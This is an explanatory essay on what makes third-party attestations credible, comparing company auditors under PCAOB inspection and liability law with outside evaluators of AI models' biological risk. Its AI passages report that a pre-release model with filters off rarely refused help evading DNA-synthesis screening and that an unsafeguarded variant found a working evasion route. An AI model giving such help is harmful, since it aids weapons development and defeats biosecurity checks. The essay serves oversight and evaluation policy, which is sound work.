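# What makes third-party attestations trustworthy: licensing, inspection and liability, from company auditors to AI evaluators

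## Why a signed opinion from an outsider can be believed

An attestation is a signed statement by an outside party that someone else's claim is true or meets a standard. Accountants sign opinions on company accounts, and engineers certify that dams are stable. The person or firm that signs is the attestor. The company whose claim is being checked usually hires the attestor, but the statement matters most to relying parties, such as investors buying shares or families living below a dam, who act on it without having hired the attestor. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has attestors too. Developers, the companies that build AI models, let outside evaluators test a model or review the company's safety practices, and the evaluators publish their conclusions.

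Some of those conclusions concern biological weapons. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days. Besides running its question sets, it had three scientists with doctorates and long laboratory experience talk to the models for a total of about 22 hours. It judged that the models' tendency to shift from practical detail to general concepts probably limits how much they could help a novice, but that an experienced person might still benefit. The published findings withhold details that a sceptic might want to check. In one sample answer, bracketed placeholders replace the dangerous objective of the test and the correct solutions. Amazon's conclusion about its Nova Premier model was less qualified. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, evaluations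 that included outside assessors put the model below the critical threshold for spreading chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose an evaluator signs a statement that a model does not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. To check it, a reader would have to repeat the test using the same questions and answers, which amount to a list of the hard steps and their solutions. SecureBio withholds material that it classes as hazardous. It also keeps some questions from developers to check whether its other questions have leaked. Developers cannot remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio says in each case whether its own cuts affect the conclusion, but the reader has to trust that assurance too.

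The reader would also need the model as the evaluator tested it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its outer filters switched off, that refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting dangerous sequences past DNA-synthesis companies' screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every one. An ordinary user cannot repeat that comparison on the released product, which has its filters on. Waiting for events to show whether the evaluator was right would not help either, because attacks are rare and attackers do not report which model they used.

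People without access to a company's unpublished data can check its claims only in part. *Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outsiders, examined Anthropic's published evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the scarce expertise behind a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that Anthropic was probably right, but noted that the finding relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and asked for a third party to examine all the unpublished data and report on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that greater disclosure is not enough, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

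The reader is left to judge whether the evaluator that signed the opinion knew how to run the test, took care, and would have reported a bad result. The reader can judge this partly by what the evaluator would lose by being wrong.

### How much an opinion promises

Readers need to know what a signer has promised before they ask what backs the signature. Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for this. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checking information other than past financial statements, starts from "engagement risk", the risk that the attestor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the attestor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, it may do less work and leave a higher risk, as long as the result still raises readers' confidence more than trivially.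 An attestor that cannot reach the agreed level, and cannot fix the problem by qualifying its opinion, must decline to give an opinion or, where the law allows, resign.

A reader can tell from the wording which level of assurance an opinion gives. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that a reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive, stating that in the practitioner's opinion the claim is fairly stated, while a limited-assurance conclusion is negative, stating that nothing in the work done suggested the claim is wrong. Limited assurance usually involves fewer tests or smaller samples. Neither level reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to zero. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) describes the same two levels in a newer standard for sustainability reports.

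The difference between the two wordings is large in the biology case. "In our opinion this model does not give a novice serious help" commits the evaluator to having looked hard enough to find such help if it existed, whereas "Nothing in our tests showed serious help" could be true after one afternoon. ICAEW points out that limited assurance covers a range of effort, so it is even more important for the attestor to say in plain English what it did. It adds that a limited review of a company's half-year accounts is safer than it looks, because the same auditor has already examined the company's books and controls in the annual audit. An attestor looking for the first time at a carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet has no such earlier work to rely on. An evaluator who spends a few days with a new AI model is arguably closer to this second case.

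Brundage and colleagues apply the scale to AI. They use "limited assurance" for an audit that examines a single system over a few weeks, mostly through the developer's programming interface, and they regard that as the peak of current practice. Such an audit can catch a developer's mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception.

The IAASB also distinguishes an "attestation engagement", in which the attestor checks someone else's measurement, from a "direct engagement", in which the attestor does the measuring, as an evaluator does when it runs its own biology tests. In ordinary usage both produce an attestation, and the relying party faces the same difficulty. Both also need criteria, the benchmarks the attestor measures against. "Serious help" has no clear meaning until someone specifies who receives the help and which safeguards are running. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release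 Testing Report* shows how much these details matter. The version meant for release refused to help with evading DNA screening, while a variant without safeguards reliably found a method that worked, though an inconvenient one. SecureBio also found that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

### What the signer stands to lose

Licensing laws allow only approved people or firms to do certain work, and the approval can be withdrawn. Entry requirements keep out some incompetent applicants. Penalties cannot do this, because the threat of a fine does not teach a firm how to test a model. Once a firm is licensed, the threat of losing the licence gives it a reason to do the work properly. The strength of that threat depends on how much of the firm's income requires the licence and whether anyone believes the authority would really revoke it.

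Inspection means that an oversight body checks how the attestor did its work. The inspector reads the working papers, which record what the attestor tested, what it found and how it reached its opinion. Inspection is the most useful support when evidence is secret, because an inspector under a duty of confidence can read the biology questions that the public must not see. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government study of AI accountability, reports suggestions for a similar body for AI.

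Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's act or statement caused. The usual claim against a careless attestor is negligence, which in common-law countries has four elements, and the claimant must prove every one:

- **Duty.** The attestor owed this claimant a duty of care. A client can normally point to its contract. Most relying parties have no contract with the attestor (lawyers say that they lack privity), and courts have disagreed for a century about which of them may sue.
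- **Breach.** The attestor fell short of the care that a reasonable professional would have taken. A wrong opinion is not enough, because careful people are sometimes wrong.
- **Causation.** The carelessness led to the harm. If the developer would have released the model whatever the evaluator wrote, or the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, the claim fails here.
- **Loss.** The claimant suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

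Secrecy makes breach hard to prove in a claim over the biology certificate. The claimant has to show what a careful evaluator would have asked the model, and the evidence is in files that the evaluator has good reason to keep confidential. A court can order disclosure only after someone sues, and a victim may never suspect that there are grounds to sue. Limited assurance makes the claim even harder, because the evaluator promised less.

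Reputation can give an attestor a reason to be accurate even without a law. It sells opinions that people trust, and a public error makes its next one less valuable. This may be partly why evaluators sometimes embarrass the companies that give them access. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report with access to unpublished material. It said publicly that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also tries to mark where its judgement rests on material that readers cannot see. An organisation protecting its reputation would behave this way, but so would one whose staff simply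 care about the risk, and readers cannot distinguish the two motives from the published reviews.

Reputation also depends on somebody finding the errors. When the evidence is secret and failures are rare, a careless evaluator can keep as clean a record as a careful one for years.

### When the assessed party pays

In most of these arrangements, the company being assessed chooses the attestor and pays the fee. The attestor has a duty to readers it has never met, but its next contract comes from the party that wants a favourable answer. This conflict matters even without bribery, because attestors know that a company can replace a strict attestor with a lenient one. A reputation for being easy to deal with can then bring an attestor more business even as it makes readers trust the attestor less.

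Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, state flatly that private auditors fail to produce high-quality audits when they share conflicts of interest with the companies they audit. They take this from earlier accounting research; their own study of nine American industries did not measure audit quality. The study found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the information is sensitive and checking is expensive, and both are true of the biology case.

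SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which companies pay, and it never accepts a fee that depends on the result. These terms remove the crudest form of the conflict of interest, but an evaluator still hopes to be invited back. In AI, the invitation may matter more than the fee, because an evaluator without early access to the model has little to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

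### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how these supports work together. An evaluator that cares only about money is choosing between shallow and careful work on a certificate. Careful work costs $300,000 more and cuts the chance that the certificate is wrong from 10% to 2%. If a wrong certificate is discovered, the evaluator faces a penalty, which here means its total loss from damages, fines, and losing its licence and future clients.

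Say that half of all wrong certificates come to light. Shallow work then carries a 5% chance of the penalty (10% × 50%) and careful work a 1% chance (2% × 50%). Care saves the evaluator 4% of the penalty on average, so it is worth $300,000 only if the penalty exceeds $7.5 million. In general, care pays when

(0.10 − 0.02) × chance of discovery × penalty > $300,000.

If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to 5%, care saves only 0.4% of the penalty, and the break-even penalty rises to $75 million. The penalty has to be ten times as large to make the same care worthwhile, even though the test and the harm from a mistake are unchanged.

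If inspections raised the chance of discovering a wrong certificate from 5% to 20%, the break-even penalty would fall from $75 million to $18.75 million. Inspectors can also penalise shallow work before any certificate proves wrong, which allows a much smaller fine. Shallow work always shows in the working papers, but it leads to an extra wrong certificate only 8% of the time. If inspectors open the files on one job in five and can recognise shallow work, a fine of just over $1.5 million for it is enough to make careful work more profitable.

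Licensing and liability affect the size of the penalty, but the attestor's own means limit how large it can be. A firm with $20 million in assets can lose no more than $20 million, even if a court awards $2 billion. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets, or too little insurance, to pay the damages a court could award.

| Chance that a wrong certificate comes to light | Penalty above which care pays | Average saving from care if the firm can lose at most $20 million |
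|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.5 million | $800,000 |
| 20% | $18.75 million | $320,000 |
| 5% | $75 million | $80,000 |

In the bottom row, the firm would spend $300,000 to save $80,000, and heavier damages would change nothing. A licence can somewhat raise the amount the firm can lose, because it puts future earnings at stake as well as present assets. If the right to practise were worth a further $60 million in future profits, the firm would have $80 million to lose, and care would just be worth its cost even at a 5% chance of discovery. That holds only if the regulator can bar the people as well as the firm, since otherwise they can reopen under a new name. Insurance gives victims somebody to collect from, but because the insurer bears the loss, the attestor has less reason to take care unless the insurer checks the work or charges careless firms more.

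The payer conflict also makes care more expensive for the evaluator, because careful work finds more faults and clients who dislike the findings may not come back. If that lost business costs another $200,000 on average, the total cost of care is $500,000, and the two break-even penalties rise to $12.5 million and $125 million. This calculation leaves out the number of people a biological attack might kill, which affects the evaluator's choice only as far as a court, a regulator or the evaluator's own conscience makes the evaluator take it into account.

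## Licensing and inspection of company auditors in the United States

A firm that audits a company listed on an American stock exchange needs a state licence and federal registration, and must let outside inspectors read its working papers. The accounting profession largely regulated itself until 2002, and some people want to copy the newer arrangement for AI.

### Enron and the end of self-regulation

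Under the old system, large accounting firms reviewed one another, and a board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews. The board could not withhold its files from people suing accounting firms, so firms had good reason to tell it little. In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest firms, and gave it a clean report.

Andersen's clients included Enron, a Texas energy trader that had kept large debts off its books. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents as federal investigators began asking questions, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the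 jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

This history suggests that reputation alone does not keep attestors careful. Andersen had a famous name to protect, and it still signed Enron's accounts. One reason may be that the partners who handled Enron gained personally from keeping a client worth $52 million a year, while they would share the harm from any disaster with tens of thousands of colleagues.

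In June 2002 another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted misstating $3.8 billion of expenses. The following month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB to oversee listed companies' auditors. Under the US Code's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019), the PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, with five full-time members. Exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants, and none may share in an accounting firm's profits. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies.

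The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The statute let the SEC remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will.

### From the licence to the sanction

State boards license individual accountants who meet education and experience requirements and pass a national examination, and can revoke their licences. A firm that wants to audit a listed company must also register with the PCAOB. An investor can learn little from registration alone. Of the 1,444 registered firms, 863 do none of the audits the PCAOB oversees, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), which cites the PCAOB's annual report. Inspectors have no such audits to examine at those firms, but the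 firms can still advertise their registration.

Sarbanes-Oxley also limits what else an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The auditor may not keep the company's books, design its financial systems or value its assets, among other things. An audit committee of directors from outside management hires the auditor and must approve any other work in advance. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. The audited company still pays the auditor, so these rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't end it. Firms also break the rules. The most common lapses at Deloitte concerned advance approval, unpaid fees, and financial and employment relationships, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).

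The US Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* (2019) requires an inspection every year for firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years for the rest. In his speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, PCAOB board member George Botic said that in 2025 the PCAOB inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits.

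The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors choose. Of the 64 audits they reviewed at Deloitte in 2025, they picked 48 because of their risks and 12 at random. A team studying particular topics, including work that the firm had sent to offshore service centres, picked the other four. Inspectors review only parts of each audit, concentrating on areas that are large, complicated or have caused trouble before. At Deloitte, they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64.

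According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors then read the working papers for each chosen area and interview the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at further papers. If they are still doubtful, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The board then decides what belongs in the report, and the firm can contest a draft before it is final.

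Inspectors see the records the auditor kept and what the company published, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can therefore show more easily that an opinion lacked support than that it was wrong. At one consumer-staples company, for example, they found that Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some of the company's businesses, and had used too small a sample to test one unit's revenue. The inspectors identified no case at Deloitte that year in which their review led to a corrected opinion.

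The published report names the auditor but not the client, which appears as "Issuer A", usually with its industry. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules. Part II covers the firm's quality control, meaning the supervision, staffing and internal checks that should prevent bad audits. Part II stays confidential for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the faults to the board's satisfaction in that time. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published more of an earlier report because the firm had missed this deadline.

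The threat of publication gives a firm a strong reason to repair its systems, but the arrangement helps investors less. A shareholder in Issuer A can learn that three of the 64 Deloitte opinions reviewed were poorly supported, but not that one of them was on their own company.

A finding in an inspection report does not by itself establish misconduct. Inspectors can refer a matter to the SEC or to the board's enforcement staff, who have to make a separate case. The sanctions listed in the law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include suspending or revoking a firm's registration, barring individuals from working with any registered firm, restricting a firm's activities, and fines. Before adjustment for inflation, the basic maximum fine for each violation is $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm, with much higher limits for deliberate, reckless or repeated misconduct.

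### KPMG and BF Borgers

In the mid-2010s, KPMG's leaders wanted to improve the firm's poor inspection results. In 2015 the firm hired a PCAOB inspection official, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. A PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked later lists through another former colleague. In 2016 KPMG staff used a list to reopen the listed audits while they still had time to complete the files, so the inspectors would have seen more careful work than the firm did elsewhere.

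The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In January 2018, prosecutors and the SEC announced charges against six people. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 in a settlement that also covered its auditors' cheating on internal training exams.

The affair suggests that KPMG's leaders cared a good deal about inspections, since they took serious legal risks to do well in them. But inspections improve work across a firm only if the firm can't tell which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG could limit its extra effort to the listed audits. The prospect of a job at an inspected firm also gave a PCAOB employee a reason to help that firm.

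BF Borgers was a small Colorado audit firm with many clients, most of them small. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new, including notes of planning meetings that never took place. At least three-quarters of the filings that relied on the firm's work involved audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards.

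The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted permanent bans from this work. The fines come to about $9,300 per filing, so the bans were probably the heavier penalty. Clients had to find new auditors, who often had to redo old audits.

PCAOB inspectors had found serious faults in BF Borgers's audits before the SEC acted, but the firm kept its registration and went on signing opinions. The SEC was eventually able to close the firm without much damage to the wider market. Banning one of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) would be far harder, because they audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. Their partners may reasonably doubt that any regulator would repeat what happened to Andersen.

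### Evidence that inspection changes audits

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett looked for an effect of inspection in share prices in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). If investors find a company's accounts more believable, the same surprise in its reported profits should move the share price further. In simplified form, the test is:

price reaction = a + b × surprise + c × (surprise × inspected)

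Here "inspected" is 1 if the company's auditor has come under the inspection regime and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the usual reaction to a surprise, and c is the amount inspection adds to it. With made-up values of b = 2 and c = 0.5, a profit surprise worth 1% of the share price would move the shares by 2% before inspection and 2.5% after it.

Companies came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett could therefore compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. They found that investors reacted significantly more strongly to earnings surprises once the regime applied. Trading around annual reports also rose. The staggered timing helps to separate the effect of inspection from that of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, which also made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.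 However, the stronger price reaction shows that investors trusted the numbers more, and that trust could have been mistaken.

Foreign companies that list in the United States need a PCAOB-registered auditor, but some governments refused to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients dislike both kinds of report, so they are useful evidence that an auditor is resisting pressure. Clients of the auditors open to inspection also showed fewer signs of having manipulated their profits.

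Nemit Shroff's *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020) examined how companies used the extra credibility and found that foreign companies raised more outside capital and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors and published the results. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from countries that refuse, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, three studies using different measures support the same conclusion, and Lamoreaux's is the closest to a direct test of whether auditors take more care when inspectors may read their files.

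### China's refusal to release working papers

China was the largest of the countries that kept American inspectors out. Its officials said that working papers might contain state secrets and forbade accounting firms to hand them over. In 2011 the SEC demanded papers from Deloitte's Shanghai firm about Longtop, a Chinese software company accused of fraud, and Deloitte replied that obeying would break Chinese law. American investors kept buying shares in Chinese companies, relying on audit opinions that American inspectors could not examine. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million of sales.

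Congress responded that December with a law barring a company's shares from American markets if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let inspectors choose which audits to review, see complete, unredacted working papers and interview staff. That autumn, inspectors reviewed four audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and found unsupported opinions in seven of the eight.

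High rates are common when inspectors first reach a country, and eight audits are a small sample. China relented soon after its companies faced delisting, which suggests that secrecy had never made inspection impossible. Earlier pressure had fallen on accounting firms, which could not obey both governments. According to Botic, inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong were continuing in 2025.

### Cost, paperwork and delay

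The best-known complaint about the system is its cost. In a June 2026 speech, *Supplemental Request for Comment*, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis said that firms had found parts of a new quality-control standard more expensive than expected, without matching benefits. The PCAOB's own spending is small compared with the market it protects. A budget of $350 million comes to $35 for every $1 million of shares, even if all the shares are worth only $10 trillion. Firms' compliance costs are much harder to measure, and they are hardest on small firms, which have fewer audits to spread them over. Investor groups accepted more time for firms to adopt the standard, but warned the board against using the delay to weaken it.

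Critics also say inspectors reward tidy files. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* reports a call for the board to separate genuine errors from "paperwork issues". The PCAOB accepts that a finding in Part I.A does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. But an outsider cannot easily tell undocumented work from work that nobody did, and failing to test whether a company records the right prices is more than a clerical error. BF Borgers is a better example for the critics, because its staff produced the paperwork without doing the audits. Inspectors can expose such a fraud through interviews and comparisons with earlier years, but only if they are looking for one.

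The complaint about slow discipline is harder to answer. Mondaq's *An Assessment of the PCAOB's Enforcement Program to Date Under Sarbanes-Oxley* counts 45 publicly announced enforcement actions by the end of 2011 and dates the first settlement with a firm to 2005. Proceedings are normally secret, and appeals can take years. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Actions* explains that if an auditor asks the SEC to review a sanction, the sanction is suspended and the board may not disclose it until the SEC lifts the suspension. This secrecy protects wrongly accused auditors, but it also gives guilty ones a reason to fight the case, because clients will not hear of it in the meantime. Senators Jack Reed and Chuck Grassley have repeatedly proposed opening the hearings to the public.

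### Falling deficiency rates and a weaker board

Inspectors usually summarise their results as a deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits that end up in Part I.A. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the Big Four's combined rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 8%. The PCAOB's figures for 2023 and 2024 show how much worse smaller firms do:

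| Firms | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% |
| Six largest US firms (Big Four, BDO USA and Grant Thornton) | 34% | 26% |
| Members of global networks on a three-year cycle | 35% | 26% |
| Eight other US firms on an annual cycle | 53% | 52% |
| Other firms on a three-year cycle | 67% | 61% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |

Inspectors deliberately look for risky audits, so these rates do not describe the average audit. It is unclear how much this selection raises the rates. At Deloitte in 2023, inspectors faulted 9 of the 42 audits chosen for risk and 3 of the 14 chosen in other ways, or 21% of each group. In 2025, all three audits they faulted had been chosen for risk.

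The drop to 8% came at a bad time for the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, that July and eventually replaced every member except Botic. Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young partner, became chair in February 2026.

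Gillison reported for Reuters in January 2026 that the PCAOB's budget for that year was cut by more than 9%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52%. The board has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC must still approve it.

Enforcement has also shrunk. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the 2025 cases were settled or decided before Williams left. The new leadership set up five specialist enforcement units in November 2026 (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*), but it had also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB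 reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend more of their time on firms' quality-control systems, with a trial in 2027 and a full change in 2028. He argues that bad audits often begin with poor training or too few staff, and that inspectors should deal with these causes. He also wants them to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients. He told an advisory group that this could lead to more audit inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

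Botic supports more attention to quality control but hesitates to abandon the current reviews of individual audits entirely, because they may have done the most to improve audits. The plan also depends on firms assessing themselves honestly. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop the requirement that the largest auditors employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. After the KPMG affair, it seems unwise to give firms more influence over where inspectors look while removing an outside check on what the firms tell them.

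George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved as much as the figures suggest. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%. He puts the odds that chance explains the group's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, but this calculation treats the inspected audits as random draws. A change in how inspectors chose them could also have lowered the rate.

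Kramer also notes that the Big Four reports all carried the same February date in 2025, whereas in 2026 two were dated 21 May, PricewaterhouseCoopers's was dated 12 June and Ernst & Young's was dated 22 July. He suspects that firms persuaded the board or, less probably, the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but he admits that this is speculation. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the industry's explanation, which is that firms are fixing the problems that earlier inspections found.

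Other figures do not settle the matter. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO USA and 33% for Grant Thornton, so inspectors were still finding many problems at some large firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found problems in 35% of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Those regulators' methods differ from the PCAOB's, but the rise means that a worldwide improvement cannot easily explain the American fall.

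The draft reports would show whether anyone removed findings, but Sarbanes-Oxley keeps them confidential. Audit firms may show the drafts to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer urges those committees to ask for them. Shareholders have no right to see the drafts and would probably have to wait for a congressional inquiry.

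## Who can sue an auditor for a negligent opinion

An investor who loses money after a bad audit can sue the auditor without waiting for Congress or the PCAOB to act, and the court can order the auditor to hand over its working papers. But the investor must first show that the auditor owed a duty of care to someone with whom it had no contract. For most of the past century, American and English judges have held that auditors usually owe no such duty.

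### Ultramares and the 32 certificates

The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on borrowed money. In February 1924 they certified a balance sheet that put Stern's net worth at about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. They gave the company 32 numbered copies to show to anyone it liked. Ultramares, a finance company that nobody had mentioned to the auditors, asked Stern for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and began to lend. It lent a further $165,000 in December 1924, and Stern went bankrupt the next month.

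The audit had been poor. A junior accountant had added up what customers owed Stern and got $644,758. A Stern employee then wrote in another $706,843 of invented sales below the total. The accountant included the new figure, assuming it would be checked later, but apparently nobody checked it. The 17 invoices behind the entry had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers. The auditors had also found errors of about $304,000 in an inventory of $347,000, and had learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once.

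A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence. The judges agreed that the evidence showed carelessness but overturned the award, because the auditors owed a duty of care only to Stern, which had hired them. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, feared that one slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Stern could show its copies to any number of lenders for loans of any size, so the auditors could not set a fee that reflected the risk.

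Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, Cardozo had let a buyer of beans recover from public weighers whom the seller had hired. The weighers had sent the buyer a copy of their certificate, knowing that he would pay according to the weight on it. They therefore knew who would rely on their work and roughly how much a mistake would cost. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo also distinguished careless words from dangerous objects. A carmaker already owed a duty to strangers whom a defective car might injure, but he declined to extend that duty to lenders who lose money by believing a document. Courts could therefore rule differently when a careless certificate leads to physical injury, as one for an AI model might.

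Ultramares could still sue for fraud. The auditors had certified as fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. If they signed without knowing whether it did, they were claiming knowledge they lacked, which counted as fraud even if they believed the statement. They had also given an opinion that the balance sheet was a true picture of the business. An opinion is fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the signer cannot have believed it. The auditors said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 suspicious ones. The court ordered a new trial on fraud. Very bad work can therefore expose an auditor to fraud claims from strangers, because a jury may infer from it that the auditor did not believe the opinion.

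### From near-privity to foreseeable users

New York still requires a relationship close to a contract before someone who did not hire the accountants can sue them for negligence. The state's Court of Appeals set three conditions in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co.* (1985). The accountants must have known that the client would use their report for a particular purpose, known which party intended to rely on it for that purpose, and done something that linked them to that party and showed that they understood its reliance.

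The court applied this test to claims by two lenders on the same day. Credit Alliance had lent millions to a company audited by Arthur Andersen after insisting on seeing audited accounts. It lost because it had never dealt with Andersen and did not allege that the company had ordered the audit for the lender's benefit. The court let European American Bank's claim against Strauhs & Kaye proceed because the bank alleged that the firm's partners had met its staff repeatedly to discuss the borrower's inventory and unpaid bills.

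Later cases show how strict the third condition is. In the New York Court of Appeals' *SEC. PAC. v. Peat Marwick*, a lender claiming losses of at least $8 million failed to meet it. In *Carter v Carlis*, investors had paid some of the auditor's fees directly, but the judges held that this was not enough without any communication between the investors and the auditor. Because direct contact can help a lender meet the condition, lenders have a reason to seek it and auditors have a reason to avoid it.

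Most American courts that have considered the question prefer the rule in section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under it, someone who carelessly supplies false business information, such as an auditor, is liable only to a limited group of people. The auditor must intend to guide that group or know that the client intends to pass the information to it. The loss must also come from the transaction the auditor had in mind or a substantially similar one. The auditor can be liable to a lender without knowing its name or having any contact with it.

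This wording leaves judges to decide how small a "limited group" must be and how much a transaction may change. William Prosser, who drafted the section, admitted that nobody involved was entirely satisfied with it and said a better version would be most welcome.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983) went much further. Harry and Barry Rosenblum had sold their catalogue showrooms to Giant Stores, a retailer, in exchange for Giant shares. Giant had invented assets and hidden bills, and the shares became worthless. The judges held that its auditor, Touche Ross, owed a duty to anyone it should reasonably have expected to receive the accounts from Giant for a proper business purpose. They saw no reason to protect a careless auditor more than a careless manufacturer, and expected liability to make auditors more thorough. Auditors already bought insurance against claims under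 federal securities law and could presumably buy more.

The judges denied that this would make liability unlimited. An investor would still have to prove that the auditor was careless, that the investor relied on the accounts and that the error caused the loss. Someone who got the report from a stockbroker instead of the company could not sue. This last condition is hard to defend on the court's own reasoning, since an auditor can foresee that reports will circulate, and a careless audit harms investors equally whether they got the report from a stockbroker or the company.

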